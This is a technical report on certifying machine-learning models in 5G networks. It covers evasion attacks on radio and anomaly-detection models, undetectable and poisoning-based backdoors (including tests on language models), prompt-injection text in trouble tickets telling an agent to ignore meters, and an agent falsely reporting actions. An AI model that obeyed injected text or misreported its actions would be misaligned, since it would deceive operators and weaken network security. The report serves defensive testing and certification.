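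Manca and colleagues altered the measurements but did not convert them back into packets that a real network would carry. They chose by hand which fields could change so that this conversion would be possible in principle. For a water meter, an attacker could change how often it connects, when, to which addresses and how much it sends, but not the device type in the subscription or the way the core counts bytes.

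### Attacks on radio models

Most other recent experiments concern the radio network. Gajjar and colleagues attacked one application that detects interference and another that switches cells off to save power. *Rogue Cell* describes an attack in which a cell reported false measurements about itself, so that the model that assigns devices to cells would predict good service from it.

In *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked CSI feedback, the compressed channel reports that a phone sends to its base station. The phone measures the channel from pilots, known signals that the base station sends, and the attacker transmits at the same time as the pilots. In *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026), two of whom work at Nokia,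 attacked models that recover data from a received 5G signal.

| Target | Access assumed | Size of the loss | How the altered input arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference detector (Gajjar and colleagues) | The model's inputs and answers, and permission to overwrite its inputs | Accuracy fell to 37% | Changed in the controller's data store |
| Power-saving application (Gajjar and colleagues) | The same | 90% of decisions were wrong, and 69% were the one the attacker wanted | The same |
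| Assignment of devices to cells (*Rogue Cell*) | Control of one cell, and a substitute for the model | The cell received 248.5% more devices than it should have | False reports, in a simulated radio network with real controller software |
| CSI feedback (Zhai and colleagues) | Full knowledge of the models and pilots, but not of the current channel | Error rose from 8% to 121% of the channel's power | Simulated radio transmission |
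| Neural receiver (Saini and colleagues) | Full knowledge of the model, but not of the current channel | Half the data blocks failed, at about a seventh of the power that plain noise would need | Added mathematically at the receiver's antennas |

In the first three attacks, the attacker falsifies numbers inside the network, so no unusual radio signal is needed. A malicious application or the operator of a cell could realistically carry out these attacks, but someone who controls only phones or meters could not.

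The CSI attack is harder to carry out. It assumed an attacker with 32 antennas, exact timing and 40% of the energy the base station puts into its pilots. Random noise of the same energy raised the error only from 8% to 9%, so the signal's design caused the damage. The attack also reduced the achievable data rate by about a quarter, even though the phone's report arrived without bit errors. When the attacker had no direct path to the phone, the error was 14% if the attacker knew only the channel's general statistics and 134% if the attacker knew the channel exactly. An evasion result for a radio model therefore means little unless it is reported with what the attacker knew.

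Saini and colleagues say that their result shows a vulnerability in the receiver model, not an attack that someone could transmit as it stands. Travelling from the attacker to the receiver would distort a real signal.

Altered signals can fool a model over the air, at least in Wi-Fi. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026) describes an attack on models that infer people's movements from the way Wi-Fi signals reflect off them. The attack used software radios to alter the part of each transmission that receivers use to measure the channel. Computing each change took 0.6 milliseconds, fast enough to keep up with a system that took a measurement every 20 milliseconds. At two of the power levels tested, 99.7% and 96.3% of ordinary data packets still arrived, so users might not notice anything wrong.

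Time can also limit an attack inside the network. Gajjar and colleagues needed four seconds to design a change for one input, using their closest copy of the interference detector. The controller acts within a second, so 87.5% of inputs would have gone through unaltered. They instead computed one fixed change in advance and added it to every input. A test budget should therefore cover the attacker's time as well as the size of the change and the number of attempts.

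### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Defences that pass a fixed set of attacks often fail once the attacker takes the defence into account. Saini and colleagues describe a similar problem in receivers with no added defence. The usual attack calculates how each small change to the input would affect the final error, then changes the input in the direction that increases the error most. In their receivers, the signal passes through ten rounds of error correction after the model, and these rounds shrink the calculated effect by a factor of more than 10,000. As a result, the attack did no better than random noise at low and moderate power, and a laboratory might have recorded the receiver as robust.

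The attack worked when the researchers instead measured the damage before error correction. At the same power, it caused block errors ten to 10,000 times as often as the usual attack. If a sophisticated attack performs no better than noise, a laboratory should therefore be suspicious, because the attack itself may have failed.

Zhai and colleagues properly tested a defence that retrains CSI models on attacked pilots, updating the attack as the models improve. Under the original attack, the defence reduced the error from 121% to 44%. Under a new attack designed against the defended models, the error rose to 59%, so the defence helped, but less than the first result suggested. They also trained a separate defended version for each attack strength and channel type they evaluated, but a vendor cannot know in advance which attacker it will face.

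The defences that Gajjar and colleagues tried were weaker. Adversarial training forced the attacker to make larger changes but did not stop the attack. Defensive distillation, which trains a second model on the first one's outputs to smooth its decisions, helped the interference detector even less.

Telecoms has had this advice since at least 2020, when *Examining Machine Learning for 5G and Beyond through an Adversarial Lens* (Usama, Mitra and colleagues) recommended testing every defence against the strongest known attack and against an adversary who adapts.

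A SCAS could follow that advice and keep its tests repeatable if it specified the search method and the effort allowed, but let the laboratory find the altered inputs. The laboratory would run a new search on each release and save the inputs it found so that another laboratory could replay them. SA3 would still have to update the search method as attacks improved.

### Copying the model and recovering its training data

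An attacker with a good copy of the abnormal-device model can look for weaknesses in private. The results of Gajjar and colleagues suggest that how often the copy agrees with the original is a poor measure of this risk. They made several copies of the interference detector, used each one to design a single fixed change, and applied each change to the original at the same maximum strength.

| Type of copy | Agreement with the original | Original's accuracy under attack |
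|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 99.6% | 37.3% |
| ResNet | 98.8% | 76.4% |
| MobileNet | 82.8% | 59.8% |
| Single layer | 62.3% | 72.0% |

The single-layer copy agreed with the original less than two-thirds of the time, yet it was more useful to the attacker than the ResNet copy. A pass mark such as "no copy may agree more than 90% of the time" would have flagged the ResNet copy but missed two more dangerous ones. The laboratory should instead measure how much damage attacks designed on the copy do to the original.

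A limit on requests would slow down copying of the model, and a laboratory could test the limit by sending requests until the product rejects them. But such a limit would not have stopped the attacker in this experiment, which learned from inputs and answers already passing through the controller.

The usual test for leaks of training data is membership inference, in which the tester tries to work out from a model's answers whether a particular record was used to train it. Models often give more confident scores to records from their training data. The laboratory could take 1,000 devices from the training set and 1,000 similar devices that were not used in training, from the same network and months. It would then set a rule for identifying training devices that wrongly flags 1% of the others. Random guessing at that rate would flag about ten of the training devices, so flagging 100 would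 be evidence of a serious leak.

The test should count devices, not records. A water meter's record for Tuesday looks much like its record for Monday, so a tester who puts one in each group would make the two groups almost indistinguishable and underestimate the leak. The test should also measure success at a low rate of wrong guesses, because a model may reveal nothing about most subscribers but expose the few with unusual habits, which average accuracy would hide.

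Differential privacy is a training method that adds noise to limit the influence of each record or device. In its simplest form, with a privacy setting *ε*, it can guarantee that the share of training devices an attack correctly identifies is at most *e*^*ε* times the share of outside devices it mistakes for training devices. With *ε* = 1 and 1% of outside devices misidentified, no attack could correctly identify more than about 2.7% of training devices. The laboratory cannot verify this guarantee from the finished model, because it depends on how the vendor trained it.

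### A guaranteed radius

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against any evasion attack up to a certain size. The standard version comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The product makes many copies of a record, adds different random noise to each, scores them all and returns the most common answer.

Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. If the winning answer has probability *p*₁ under this noise and the runner-up has probability *p*₂, no change to the record smaller than the following radius can alter the answer:

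*R* = (*σ* / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

The inverse normal function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It gives 1.28 for 0.9 and −1.28 for 0.1, a difference of 2.56. With *σ* = 0.5, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

Changing the record moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. If the move is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so most votes must stay the same. In the worst case, a straight boundary separates the "abnormal" votes from the "normal" ones and the attacker moves directly towards it. The "abnormal" share then falls from 90% to 50% after a move of 1.28 standard deviations, which is again 0.64.

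The laboratory can only estimate the probabilities from a sample. If the model classifies all of 1,000 noisy copies as "abnormal", the laboratory can be 99.9% confident that the true probability of "abnormal" is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of 1.23. Using 100,000 copies would take a hundred times as much computing but increase the radius by just over half, to 1.91.

A small radius has an intuitive meaning for an image because every pixel uses the same scale and a change that is small in total is often invisible to a person. Network counters have different units, and a change to them doesn't have to be invisible. The limit on the attacker is that the hijacked device must still do its job.

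Suppose the vendor divides each counter by its normal variation among water meters, which is five addresses and 200 bytes a night. Two extra addresses then count as 0.4 and 100 extra bytes as 0.5. The combined distance is √(0.4² + 0.5²), or 0.64, so a meter that makes both changes reaches the edge of the radius. A hijacked meter that cuts its contacts from 300 addresses to four moves by about 59, which is far outside the radius. The guarantee would therefore protect against minor adjustments, but not against an attacker who redesigns the malware to contact far fewer addresses.

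The vendor could instead add the noise to the natural logarithm of each counter, so that distances measure ratios. A radius of 0.64 would then cover any change to a single counter by a factor of up to 1.9. This scale is more sensible, but the radius is still far too small to cover a drop from 300 addresses to four, which is a factor of 75. Some inputs, such as the device type, are categories, so adding a number to them makes no sense. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains that the noise need not be normally distributed, and that other kinds of noise give guarantees for other measures of distance. A specification would have to define the noise and the distance together, based on what a device can change.

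The guarantee also applies only if the product uses smoothing in service. With 1,000 copies per record, an operator with a million meters would have to compute a billion scores each time it checked them all. That may be practical for a small model that runs once a night, but much less so for one that has to respond within a second.

### Formal verification

A formal verification tool tries to prove that a model meets a stated rule for every input in a given range. For example, the laboratory might ask for proof that the abnormality score stays above the alarm level for any meter that contacts between 50 and 300 addresses, whatever the values of its other counters.

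Interval analysis is the simplest method. The tool carries a lower and an upper limit through each calculation in the model and checks the limits on the final score. Because it doesn't track how quantities depend on each other, the limits can be far too wide. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, then *x* − *x* is always 0, but interval analysis gives a range from −1 to 1. In a model with many layers, this extra width builds up until the tool can't prove a rule that is true.

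Exact methods avoid the slack by dividing the problem into cases. Many neural networks consist of units that are either on or off, and each unit whose state the tool cannot determine may double the number of cases. Fifty such units could give about a million billion cases, although good tools rule out most of them without checking them individually.

Verification so far covers only some telecoms models. Saini and colleagues cite Shen and Li (2025), who used interval analysis to verify neural decoders for one family of error-correcting codes on a simple noisy channel, but say that such work covers decoders on their own and not complete neural receivers. Current tools can probably verify a small abnormal-device model with a few dozen inputs, at least for narrow ranges, but they cannot verify a language model with billions of parameters.

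Verification may be most useful for rules that cover only part of a model's behaviour. Nobody can specify the right score for every traffic pattern, but an operator could require that contacting more addresses never lowers the score when everything else stays the same. A model would clearly pass or fail this rule. The rule would prevent a hijacked meter from hiding by adding harmless connections, though the meter could still hide by making fewer.

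### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor search tool usually works backwards from the effect, looking for one small change that makes the model score all the hijacked devices it is applied to as normal. To test the tool, the laboratory can plant backdoors in other models of the same kind and count how many the tool finds.

The search depends on guessing the trigger's form. If the trigger is three registrations separated by two particular intervals, each a whole number of seconds up to an hour, there are about 13 million combinations. A laboratory that can compute 10,000 scores a second could try them all in 22 minutes. But the laboratory doesn't know that the trigger has this form. The trigger could just as well involve the last digits of the byte counts on several nights.

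Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no efficient search can find certain backdoors. They consider a dishonest vendor who trains a model for a customer and keeps a secret key. With the key, the vendor can slightly change any input so that the model gives the output the vendor wants.

In the first, the vendor adds a hidden check for a digital signature to an existing model. A tester who can only submit inputs cannot feasibly find even one on which the altered model differs from the original. This method works for any model and assumes only that nobody can forge the signatures. A tester who examines the model's internals might still find the check.

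In the second version, even a tester with the complete model, the training data and the random numbers used in training cannot efficiently tell whether the backdoor is there. The vendor runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof covers two fairly simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random units. It assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, which concern lattices in the first case and finding hidden structure in random data in the second. The proof does not extend to deep networks trained in the ordinary way, but that is not evidence that they are safe.

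Goldwasser and colleagues describe their result as a major obstacle to certifying robustness. A vendor could deliver a model in which every input has a harmful variant, and no efficient test could distinguish it from one with no such variants. Smoothing, which they propose as a partial remedy, gives a guarantee that holds for the delivered model whoever trained it. If the radius for a hijacked meter is 0.64, no smaller secret change can hide it. But they warn that a vendor who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. They also suggest that the customer supply the random numbers for training, which would be a check on the training process.

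According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), an attacker who can only poison data is in a weaker position. The result applies to backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those examples taught the model to recognise the trigger, anyone with as many labelled examples, including a defender, can repeat the training and obtain a program that recognises it too.

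Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rose together. When the secret was a cryptographic rule believed to be hard to learn, neither did better than chance.

The result is hard to apply in certification because the defender needs labelled inputs that contain the trigger, and a laboratory testing a new product has none. It is more useful to an operator that has already caught some hijacked meters using a backdoor and wants to find the rest.

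### A draft test case

The following test case for evasion uses the SCAS format. The GSMA's rules don't allow a test to add to its requirement, so the requirement has to state the limits on the attack. The percentages are suggestions.

| Part of the test case | Draft content |
|---|---|
| Name | Detection of hijacked devices that adapt their traffic |
| Requirement | The NWDAF shall flag at least 95% of hijacked devices of the types listed by the vendor, and at least 80% after an attacker has adapted their traffic. It shall flag no more than 0.1% of normal devices. The attacker may test up to 100 traffic patterns per device and see the score for each. The attacker may change the number, timing, size and destinations of connections, and the number and timing of registrations. Each hijacked device must still contact at least 100 different addresses a day. |
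| Threat | Evasion: an attacker changes a hijacked device's behaviour so that the model scores it as normal. |
| Purpose | To verify the three rates for a named release and configuration. |
| Initial state | The tester has installed the product by the vendor's instructions. The model is not learning. The fingerprints of the model file, scaling settings and alarm score match the vendor's signed list. |
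| Preconditions | The tester has an emulated core network with simulated devices. The tester also has one day's traffic from each of 2,000 hijacked and 20,000 normal devices, drawn at random from a collection that no vendor has seen. The named version of the search program has evaded a reference detector in at least 180 of 200 trials. |
| Steps | 1. Replay the traffic of all 22,000 devices through the emulated network and record which ones the NWDAF flags. 2. For each hijacked device, run the search program on recorded data, with the stated random seed, for up to 100 patterns. 3. Keep the lowest-scoring pattern that still meets the requirement's limits. 4. Replay the 2,000 chosen patterns through the emulated network. 5. Confirm that each device contacted at least 100 addresses, and record which ones the NWDAF flags. |
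| Expected result | The NWDAF flags at least 1,917 of the 2,000 hijacked devices in step 1, at least 1,630 of the 2,000 in step 5, and at most 12 of the 20,000 normal devices. Any other result is a fail. |
| Evidence | Fingerprints, the score and flag for every device, the altered traffic patterns, the search program's version and seed, and a log of every previous attempt at this test on the same release. |

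The pass marks, calculated with the exact method, give 95% confidence in each rate. The search uses recorded data because trying 100 patterns in real time would take 100 simulated days. The final replay then checks that the core functions would produce those records, a check that Manca and colleagues left for future work.

The minimum of 100 addresses stops the search from "evading" the model by making a hijacked meter behave exactly like a normal one, which harms nobody. It also excludes a patient attacker whose meters contact only four addresses a night. SA3 would have to decide how much harm a device must be able to do before the model has to catch it, and a vendor and an operator might well disagree about that.

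The reference detector guards against a search program that doesn't work, but it cannot show that a better program would also fail to find a backdoor, so a backdoored model could pass the whole test.

### Language models and agents

Some of these tests would still apply if a vendor replaced the abnormal-device model with a language model, or with an agent that reads its scores and acts on them. The file test works unchanged if the operator runs the model on its own computers. If the operator accesses the model over the internet, the operator cannot calculate the file's fingerprint, and the provider could change the model after the test.

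The counting rules also work as long as the agent must choose from a short list of actions, such as disconnecting a meter, restricting it or leaving it alone. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the laboratory would have to run each case several times or switch the randomness off. It should also check what happened in the emulated network, because an agent may report that it disconnected a meter when it did not.

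The limits on the attacker would need rewriting. An agent might read trouble tickets or device names, and an attacker could insert text in them telling it to ignore certain meters. A smoothing radius for counters does not apply to such text, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. The laboratory could still test a fixed collection of such messages and search for new ones, but the search space would be far larger than that of a meter's few dozen counters.

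A fixed limit outside the model is much easier to test. If the rule is that an engineer must approve any disconnection beyond the first 100 in an hour, the laboratory can have the agent request 101 in an hour and check whether the last one is held for approval.

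## Auditing the training process and re-certifying after updates

No test of a finished model can rule out a backdoor, so a certifier also needs evidence of how the vendor trained it. NESAS auditors already review how vendors build and maintain software. An audit of training would also have to cover the data, settings and random numbers used to train a particular model, and it would have to work for vendors that replace the model every month.

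### What an auditor would inspect

Ericsson's *MLSecOps*, a white paper on securing machine learning in telecoms, recommends that developers log access to training data, keep old versions of data and models, make every training run traceable, and sign finished models. The paper is a vendor's statement of good practice, and it includes no audit results or figure for how many Ericsson products follow these practices.

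Regulators of medical devices ask for much the same. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises devices that contain trained models, and its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lists questions for manufacturers, including what stops someone from adding or deleting training data to change how the model performs. The FDA also wants manufacturers to keep the test data away from the people developing the model.

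An auditor could check some of these controls directly, but would have to take the vendor's word for others.

| Item | What an auditor can verify | What rests on the vendor's word |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data and code | Whether an account without permission can change the training data, and whether the log shows the attempt | That nobody with permission misused it |
| Link between a model and its data and settings | Whether retraining from the recorded inputs produces the same model | That the vendor did not discard earlier, less flattering runs |
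| Checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) | Whether rerunning a stretch of training leads from one checkpoint to the next | The stretches that the auditor does not rerun |
| Third-party model | Its fingerprint and where the vendor obtained it | How the third party trained it |
| Signature | Whether the product refuses an unsigned model | That whoever signed the model had checked it |
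| Parts list | Whether the listed files match those in the product | That the list includes every dataset, since a dataset leaves no file in the product |

The most informative check is to repeat the training. The auditor picks a model running in an operator's network, calculates its fingerprint and asks for the matching training record. This should identify the frozen dataset, the code version, the settings and the seed, which is the number the software uses to generate its random choices. The auditor then reruns the training from that record. If the new model has the same fingerprint, the recorded data, code, settings and seed produced the model in the network. An abnormal-device model with a few dozen inputs might take only hours to retrain, but the auditor would need the same hardware and software versions, because small differences in rounding can change the result.

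An exact match does not rule out the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described, because a rerun with the vendor's random numbers would reproduce the backdoor too. They suggested that the customer supply these numbers, and the auditor could do this by choosing the seed after the vendor has frozen the data and code.

Repeating the whole training of a large language model would cost too much. The auditor could instead rerun a few stretches between checkpoints, chosen at random after the vendor has handed over the fingerprints of all the checkpoints. With 100 stretches, rerunning five would cost about 5% of the original training. The auditor would have a 42% chance of picking at least one altered stretch if there were ten, but only a 5% chance if there were one.

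If the vendor bought or downloaded a model and then trained it further, the training record may start only when the vendor obtained it. The auditor can repeat the further training, but a backdoor already in the original model would be in both the vendor's model and the auditor's.

Signing matters more when vendors update models often. Ericsson says a model built into a product may not need its own authenticity check if the operator has verified the whole product. A model delivered separately does need one, and with monthly retraining most models would be delivered that way. The auditor can test the signing procedure by submitting a model with no approval record. If the system signs it, the signature shows only that the file came from the vendor's computers.

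### Why a parts list has to go deep

An AI bill of materials lists the components behind a model, including any third-party model, the datasets, the training libraries and the files that scale the inputs. CycloneDX and SPDX, two open formats for software bills of materials, both have fields for models and datasets. When someone finds a flaw in a library or poisoned data in a public dataset, an operator that has these lists can search them for affected products.

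A flaw in smartcards shows what can happen without one. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) examines certificates issued under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which laboratories check a product against security claims chosen by its vendor. It covers ROCA, a flaw in how certain Infineon chips generated cryptographic keys. In June 2017 a memo to all EU members named two affected card products. Estonia's identity cards had the flaw too, but the government learned of it only in September, shortly before elections in which people could vote online with the cards.

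Janovsky and colleagues later traced the two products to their chips and found more than a hundred other certificates that referred to those chips. Estonia's certificate was not among them, because its cards used a different chip with the same faulty library. Similarly, a parts list for an NWDAF that stopped at "anomaly detection model, version 4" would do little to help identify other products that share a faulty component with that model.

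### Whether an updated product is the same product

A certificate applies to a named version, and vendors can change that version in very different ways.

A software patch may leave the model file and its fingerprint unchanged. Even then, the model's test results still hold only if the patch has not changed the model's inputs, since a change in scaling alone can determine whether a detector works. A laboratory can check this easily by running the same 22,000 device records through the model before and after the patch and comparing the scores. If every score matches, the patch has not affected the model on those records, and the laboratory needs to repeat only the ordinary software tests.

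A scheduled retraining produces a new model file from the same process. The new model may match the old one's detection rate but miss different devices, so an operator cannot assume it will catch the hijacked meters the old one caught. It counts as the same product only if the certificate defines the product by its process and performance limits.

Tuning a model on each operator's own data multiplies the number of models. A vendor with 20 customers and monthly updates would have 240 versions a year, most of which it might never see if the operators do the tuning. The original model's certificate provides little assurance about these versions. An operator that tunes on records from hijacked meters can poison a model that was sound when the vendor delivered it.

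A model that learns in live use has no fixed version. The draft evasion test requires a model that has stopped learning, so its result would apply only to a copy frozen on the day of the test. The attacker who raises the meters' traffic a little each week could also influence the model directly, without waiting for the vendor to collect a new dataset. To make the model stable enough to certify, the vendor could freeze a copy every night and treat each copy as a retrained model, or limit how far the learning may move the alarm score.

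Common Criteria already separates minor changes from major ones. For a minor change, a vendor can write an analysis of its impact and release a maintenance update without repeating the whole evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 such updates to products in which someone had found a vulnerability after certification. One changed the instructions to ensure that a vulnerable feature, disabled by default, stayed disabled. Another, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. Several rested on the claim that the flaws lay outside the certified part of the product, but the reasons for that claim are in the impact analyses, which are not public.

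A telecoms scheme that let vendors call a retraining "minor" would create the same problem, because buyers could not tell whether the label was accurate. Defining the permitted changes in advance, as the FDA does, would be better.

### How FDA approves changes in advance

A manufacturer normally has to apply again before significantly changing an authorised medical device, but US law also lets FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application. The current edition of FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), keeps the three-part plan from the earlier edition. It also has a decision flowchart and example scenarios, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

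The three parts, as the 2024 edition sets them out, are:

- a description of each planned change, including whether it will happen automatically and whether every device will get the same version;
- a protocol for handling data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with pass marks fixed in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together.

Before releasing a change, the manufacturer checks whether the plan describes it and whether the protocol was followed. If so, the manufacturer documents and releases the change. If the plan doesn't describe the change, the ordinary rules apply. If the plan describes the change but the manufacturer didn't follow the protocol, the manufacturer will probably need to submit a new application. If a model misses a pass mark, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the model. It may test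 again only if it can trace the failure to a cause outside the plan.

The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers must follow an approved plan. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally becomes unlawful to sell, and FDA can seek to have it seized.

FDA gives hypothetical examples, two of which translate well to the abnormal-device model.

| FDA's example | Allowed by the plan | Needs a new application | Telecoms equivalent |
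|---|---|---|---|
| Software that warns of instability in intensive-care patients | Retraining that reduces false alarms while detection stays within a set margin | A claim to predict instability before it begins | Retraining for fewer false alarms would be allowed, but a claim to predict hijackings would not |
| Software that analyses pictures of skin lesions | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves | Byte counts from another vendor's UPF would be allowed, but free-text trouble tickets would not |

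The patient monitor example depends on a rule for deciding that a new model is "no worse" than an old one. Suppose a telecoms plan allows the detection rate to fall by at most one percentage point, and a laboratory runs both models on the same *n* hijacked devices. The new model misses *b* devices that the old one caught, and catches *c* that the old one missed. With 95% confidence, the change in the detection rate is no worse than approximately:

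(*c* − *b*)/*n* − 1.645 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

With 2,000 devices, a model that loses 28 and gains 20 has a bound of −0.97 points, so it passes. One that loses 30 and gains 20 has a bound of −1.08 points and fails.

The choice of "old" model is just as important. The model that passed had a detection rate 0.4 percentage points lower than its predecessor's. If each monthly retraining caused the same drop, and the laboratory compared each model only with its predecessor, twelve retrainings could lower the detection rate from 97% to about 92% even though every model passed. The FDA therefore recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the latest one.

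### Limits of the medical model

The FDA's method has weaknesses when applied to security. Its pass marks concern patients, who do not adapt to the software as attackers do, so a telecoms plan would also need to include detection rates under attack. The FDA also recommends publishing a summary of the planned changes and tests. This helps buyers, but if an operator published its retraining dates, the attacker would know when to start raising the meters' traffic.

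Another difficulty is that manufacturers can learn too much from test data they use more than once. The FDA lets them run the tests themselves and asks how they will avoid this. A telecoms vendor that never received the laboratory's records would learn only whether each model passed. Twelve pass-or-fail results a year would reveal very little about 22,000 devices.

Guidance on local and automatic changes is less settled. One of FDA's examples is ventilator software that the manufacturer retrains for particular patients at different sites, which resembles tuning on an operator's data. FDA will consider automatic changes, but says they add complexity and suggests setting boundaries on them. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), agreed by an international forum of medical device regulators, warns that some countries may not allow local changes,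 and some may not accept these plans at all. A mobile operator with networks in several countries could face the same problem.

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found that most makers of AI medical devices do not use these plans and called this a "missed opportunity". The initial work may be part of the reason. According to IMDRF, a plan takes longer to prepare and review than an ordinary application, and a manufacturer that later revises the plan will probably need approval again. The method is therefore a working legal procedure, but experience with it is limited. Low uptake does not show whether the approved changes were safe.

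### A monthly retraining under four rules

Suppose the vendor retrains one common version of the abnormal-device model every month. All the durations are assumptions. A full evaluation takes 40 working days, with 15 for software tests, 10 for data checks, 10 for model tests and 5 for the report. A month has 21 working days.

If the laboratory repeats every test, certifying each model takes almost two months, by which time the vendor has trained another and is about to train a third. Twelve evaluations take 480 working days, almost a full year's work for two teams. Meanwhile, the operator has to choose between an old certified model and a newer, uncertified one that may catch more attacks.

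The laboratory could run a fixed subset of the tests in five days, spending one day checking the new data's records and fingerprints, three on the draft evasion test, and one on the model file and the report. However, the vendor would know which tests are coming and may let the model get worse on the others, so that it leaks more about its training data, for example. The laboratory could reduce this risk by adding one of the remaining tests at random each month.

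With a pre-approved plan, the vendor spends a day confirming that the retraining falls within the permitted range. The laboratory then runs the three-day evasion test on its sealed records, which takes one day of staff time because the replay is automatic. Reviewing the original plan takes 20 days. If the vendor adds a new data source or changes the type of model, the laboratory repeats the full evaluation.

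Under process certification, the laboratory spends ten days a year auditing the training pipeline, and the vendor runs its own automatic checks for a day before releasing each model. The laboratory also runs the ten-day model tests on two of the year's twelve monthly models, chosen at random. If only one model were bad, the laboratory would have a one in six chance of testing it, so the operator depends heavily on monitoring.

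| Rule | Wait before release | Laboratory time in the first year | How a bad model could reach the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat every test | 40 days | 480 days | It passes by chance or has a backdoor that no test finds |
| Repeat a fixed subset | 5 days | 60 days | Its fault lies outside the subset |
| Approve a range of changes | 4 days | 32 days, including 20 for the plan | The range is too wide, or the vendor wrongly treats a change as covered |
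| Certify the process and monitor | 1 day | 30 days | Nobody tests it before release |

On these assumptions, repeating every test is too slow for a model that is updated monthly. The pre-approved plan needs about half the laboratory time of the fixed subset and still includes an independent test before each release, so it looks like the best of the four options if someone can write a narrow enough plan. Local tuning strengthens the case for the plan, because 240 models a year would need 1,200 days of laboratory time with the fixed subset and about 260 with the plan.

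The one advantage of the fastest rule is that an operator can have a retrained model the day after attackers invent a new way to hide hijacked meters. A plan could allow for this with an emergency release, limited to a few weeks and followed by the normal tests.

### How quickly certificates lose their value

A certificate can become misleading even if the vendor changes nothing. Janovsky and colleagues collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates and automatically matched them with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. Excluding smartcards, whose makers seldom report flaws to that database, they found 362 certified products with at least one known vulnerability. About 59% of the matched vulnerabilities became public after the certification date.

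Mariia Bakhtina, a researcher at the same university, Masaryk University in Brno, Czechia, cited this result in an interview in November 2026. *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026) gives the figure as roughly six in ten and dates the analysis to 2024. Bakhtina argues that a certificate shows a buyer what a laboratory evaluated at one moment, but not what people have found since or whether the certificate is still active.

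The 59% is a share of vulnerabilities, not of certified products. It also doesn't measure how quickly certificates decay, since a product certified ten years ago has had longer to collect new flaws than one certified last year. When the researchers checked the matches for a sample of 100 certificates by hand, 89% were right, and they think they probably missed other matches.

The remaining 41% of flaws may be more troubling for a certifier, because they were public before the certificate was issued. Some may have been harmless in the certified configuration, but a laboratory could at least have looked them up.

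Products evaluated to a higher assurance level tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, with a correlation of −0.28, though the level had almost no relation to the number of vulnerabilities. The withdrawal of a certificate was a poor indicator that a product was vulnerable. Of 43 certificates valid for less than a year, only two belonged to products with a known vulnerability, so vendors probably ended most of them for other reasons.

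Telecoms has no certified models from which to calculate similar figures. Models can also become outdated in a way that encryption software does not. If a water company installs new meters that report every hour, the abnormal-device model may start to flag them all, even though nobody has found a flaw in the model or changed it. A search of a vulnerability database would not reveal this problem.

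### What drift monitoring can detect

Drift monitoring compares the data or scores a model produces in service with a reference period. One common measure, the population stability index, sorts the values into bands and compares the share in each:

PSI = Σ (*a* − *r*) × ln(*a* / *r*)

Here *r* is a band's share in the reference period and *a* is its share now. As a rule of thumb, a total below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a major change.

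| Addresses a meter contacts each night | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 80% | 0.012 |
| Two to five | 9% | 18% | 0.062 |
| More than five | 1% | 2% | 0.007 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.081 |

The index stays below 0.1, so the monitor raises no alarm. Yet in a network with a million meters, another 10,000 are now contacting more than five addresses a night. The index detects broad changes well, such as a new type of meter, but it poorly detects the rare changes that the abnormal-device model is meant to find. An operator would need a separate limit for the rare bands.

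The reference period also has to stay fixed. A meter that raises its traffic by 1% a week sends about 4% more after four weeks, which looks like ordinary variation if the monitor compares each month with the last. After a year the increase is 68%, which is obvious if the monitor compares it with data from the time of certification.

To measure how well the model still detects hijacked devices, the operator needs devices whose true state it knows. It could keep a few hundred test meters, make some of them behave as if hijacked, and count how many the model flags. Even a perfect drift monitor could not replace this test, because traffic can change without affecting detection, and attackers can find a way past the model without visibly changing the network's overall traffic.

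### False alarms and who must act

A sensitive monitor can raise too many false alarms. Suppose it checks 30 inputs every day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, there will be at least one false alarm on 26% of days (1 − 0.99³⁰), or about 95 days a year. To cut this to one day a month, the operator would need to lower each input's false alarm rate to about 0.1%, and the monitor would then miss more small changes.

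In large networks, even very small changes can be statistically significant. If the share of meters that register twice a night rises from 5.0% to 5.1%, a standard test on a million meters will show a highly significant change, although it is probably harmless. Alarm limits should therefore depend on the size of a change as well as on whether it could be due to chance.

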